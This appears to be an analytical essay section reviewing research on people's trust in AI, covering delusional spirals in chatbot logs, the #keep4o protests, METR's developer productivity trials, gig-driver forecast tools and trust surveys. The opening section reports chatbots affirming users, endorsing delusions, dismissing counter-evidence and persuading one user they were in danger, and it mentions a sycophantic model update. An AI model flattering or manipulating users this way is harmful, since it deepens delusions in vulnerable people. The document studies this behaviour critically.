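Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in light of conflicting evidence, so it is an extreme case of an entrenched view. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Some answered a public call for people harmed by chatbots. Others came through a support group, the Human Line Project, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

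The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. About half of the participants came to believe in a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. An AI model labelled every message, and people checked small samples of its labels. The shares in the table are averages across participants.

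| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that most human checkers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Dismissed counter-evidence | 2.7% | none in the sample |

The first figure is fairly reliable, and the second is probably much too high. The last is hard to use at all because the check sample contained no flagged cases to confirm. The 2.7% rate at which chatbots dismissed counter-evidence is a share of all their messages, and in the great majority of their messages no counter-evidence came up. If it came up in one exchange in twenty, chatbots would have dismissed it more than half the time.

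In one participant's log, for example, the user doubted that the AI was sentient and brought it articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. This resembles the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model that chooses evidence to please the user, except that here the user brought in outside evidence and the chatbot explained it away.

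Everyone in the study had come to harm, so the logs can't show how common such cases are. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users, and a chatbot might affirm users 65% of the time in harmless conversations too.

Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to study how users and chatbots influenced each other. Their statistical model fitted the messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it became the larger effect after about two turns.

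This evidence is about timing and doesn't prove cause, since a bad week in the user's life could affect many messages in a row. The researchers tracked only messages that endorsed delusions, leaving refusals and corrections for later work, so we can't yet tell from the logs what might have helped. Still, the findings are a reason to test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. Starting a new conversation might help, because the chatbot then has no earlier messages to be consistent with. But one participant kept a text that restored the chatbot's personality and pasted it into each new conversation.

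### Protests over the removal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. Early in 2026, it announced that developers' access to GPT-4o would end that February.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) gives reasons not to assume that a flattering AI had won the protesters over. Two researchers read 1,482 posts written by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some of these users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building routines around it, so switching was a real loss even if GPT-5 was the better model. Many others objected mainly to having no choice.

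Someone can want GPT-4o back while knowing that it makes mistakes, so the protests aren't evidence that users thought it was accurate. The protesters also weren't defending the sycophantic April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

Some posts made claims that a researcher could check, such as that GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable. These claims may have been unfair to the new model, since users were comparing a few days with it to months with the old one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examines the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and concludes that the models' empathy had not changed. It also leans towards explaining the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That explanation goes too far, because users may have been right about some other change even if the newer models are just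 as empathetic. It also leaves out the people who needed the model for work.

A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that the biggest group of posts, 30% of those it could classify, was about people's experiences with GPT-4o or OpenAI's response to the dispute. Neither collection of posts can show what most users thought, because people who were content with GPT-5 or hadn't noticed the change had no reason to post under the hashtag.

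### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Users can also be wrong about what an AI does for them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. But tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, according to a later update (METR, 2026).

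The developers didn't notice the slowdown, even though they knew how long each task had taken. Nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who finished a job in 95 minutes with AI never found out that it would have taken 80 minutes without it. Each developer had only about 15 tasks to compare, and tasks differ greatly in size. If a typical task takes between half and twice as long as the average one, chance alone will often throw off a developer's comparison by a third or more, which is enough to hide a 19% slowdown.

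Chance explains why experience didn't correct the developers, but not why they were wrong in the same direction, since random errors would have made some of them too pessimistic. They may all have expected AI to help, or work may feel faster when there is less typing. They were skilled people judging a tool in their own field, yet they overestimated it much as Jones and colleagues' students did when nobody showed them the right answers.

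METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took those ten 18% less time with AI (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more). Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026.

METR also thinks its estimates are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI seemed most useful. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up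 of between 5% and 25% depending on the context, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high values.

Refusing paid work is stronger evidence of belief than a survey answer, but it doesn't show that the belief is right. The developers in the first trial also believed they were working faster.

### Gig drivers with uncertain forecasts

Drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash find out each week what they earned, so they get some of the outcome feedback that chatbot users lack. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 of them a tool that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would make. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the estimates:

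- an average for each hour and for the whole week
- an average for each hour and each day
- a range as well as the average, running from a poor result (the 10th percentile) to a good one (the 90th)
- the same range, worded as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn instead of what "you" would earn

Drivers trusted the tool more, and were more willing to plan with it, when they thought its estimates had been accurate. This result, from real work with real money at stake, matches laboratory findings. The ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by making the tool's errors more visible.

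Ranges might do this because a driver who expects $20 an hour and earns $16 has seen the tool fail, whereas the same $16 would count as a success if the tool had given a range of $14 to $27. When past earnings are a good guide, a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the result about 80% of the time, while a single figure is almost never exactly right.

Daily figures and the more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust in it was low. Changing the wording doesn't make a forecast more accurate, so this extra reliance was an improvement only if the drivers had been relying on the tool too little. The study had only about 13 drivers for each design, and its main results concern how accurate drivers thought the tool was. Drivers also learned little about the hours they didn't work, so they had no direct way to tell whether another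 schedule would have paid better.

### What people say about their trust

Surveys reach more kinds of users than these studies do, but they rely on self-reports. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, how ChatGPT's false but plausible answers had affected their trust. Of these, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large loss.

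Some participants were sceptical from the beginning, and a person who already expects one answer in ten to be wrong learns little from a wrong answer, so the 49% aren't necessarily stubborn. The 31% doesn't reflect the effect of experience alone, because some of those people first heard of the problem from the questionnaire and lost trust while filling it in.

Losing trust didn't necessarily mean giving up the tool. Since 79% of the participants used such systems at least weekly and about half reported some loss of trust, roughly a third or more must have done both. That can be sensible. One participant described trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70–80% when it would. An answer doesn't become less accurate because more depends on it, so this person seems to be adjusting reliance, which should depend on the stakes.

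Ryser and colleagues also cite two large surveys. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. In the other, by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI output. The 66% figure combines very different uses, some of which need little checking. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph they wrote can see at a glance whether the result is right, and has little need to look anything up.

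### Changing minds or changing users

All these surveys asked people once. Repeating a survey a year later would show whether average trust had changed, but not whether anyone had changed their mind. Suppose that 60 of an assistant's 100 users trust it in 2025. A year later, 65 of the same people do, but 100 newcomers have joined and only 45 of them trust it. Trust among all users has fallen from 60% to 55%, though it rose among the original users. If instead nobody joined or changed their mind, but half of the 40 sceptics stopped using the assistant, trust would rise from 60% to 75%.

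Sharma and colleagues faced this problem with the Claude ratings. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the change. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have produced some of the rise, because when users have fewer plain errors to complain about, troubling conversations make up a larger share of what they rate. Qiu and colleagues faced similar uncertainty when they searched ChatGPT conversations for lock-in.

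A survey can compare the same people over time by asking each of them about several dates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and people expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure relies on memory, however, and people who find AI very useful now may remember it as more useful than it was.

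Some of the current estimates also look too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI. METR hopes to survey the same people again so it can compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report then.

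### Accurate views that go out of date

A belief about an AI can also become wrong because the AI has changed. Suppose a developer tried AI tools in early 2025, correctly concluded that they slowed her down, and stopped using them. By 2026 her conclusion is probably wrong, even though she hasn't ignored or misread any evidence. A colleague who wrongly believed in 2025 that AI made him 20% faster, and who still believes it, may be right by 2026 without having learned anything. A researcher who tested them both that year would find him better calibrated.

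This makes it risky to treat every mistaken view of AI as entrenched. If a system's error rate halves each year, a person who correctly learned two years ago that it was wrong 20% of the time now expects four times as many errors as it makes. She may have had no reason to look for newer evidence. Once she looks, she will learn faster if she gives her old record less weight, as Nadia would have done when the developer replaced her assistant.

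To do this, a user has to know that the system has changed, which may not be clear from its name. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a user who had found the model frank in March had no warning that it might flatter her in late April. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

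Research findings go out of date in the same way. In METR's 2026 survey, the organisation's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking that this made their estimates more realistic, though it also considers that they may give the old result too much weight. Nobody measured how much AI was helping them, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.
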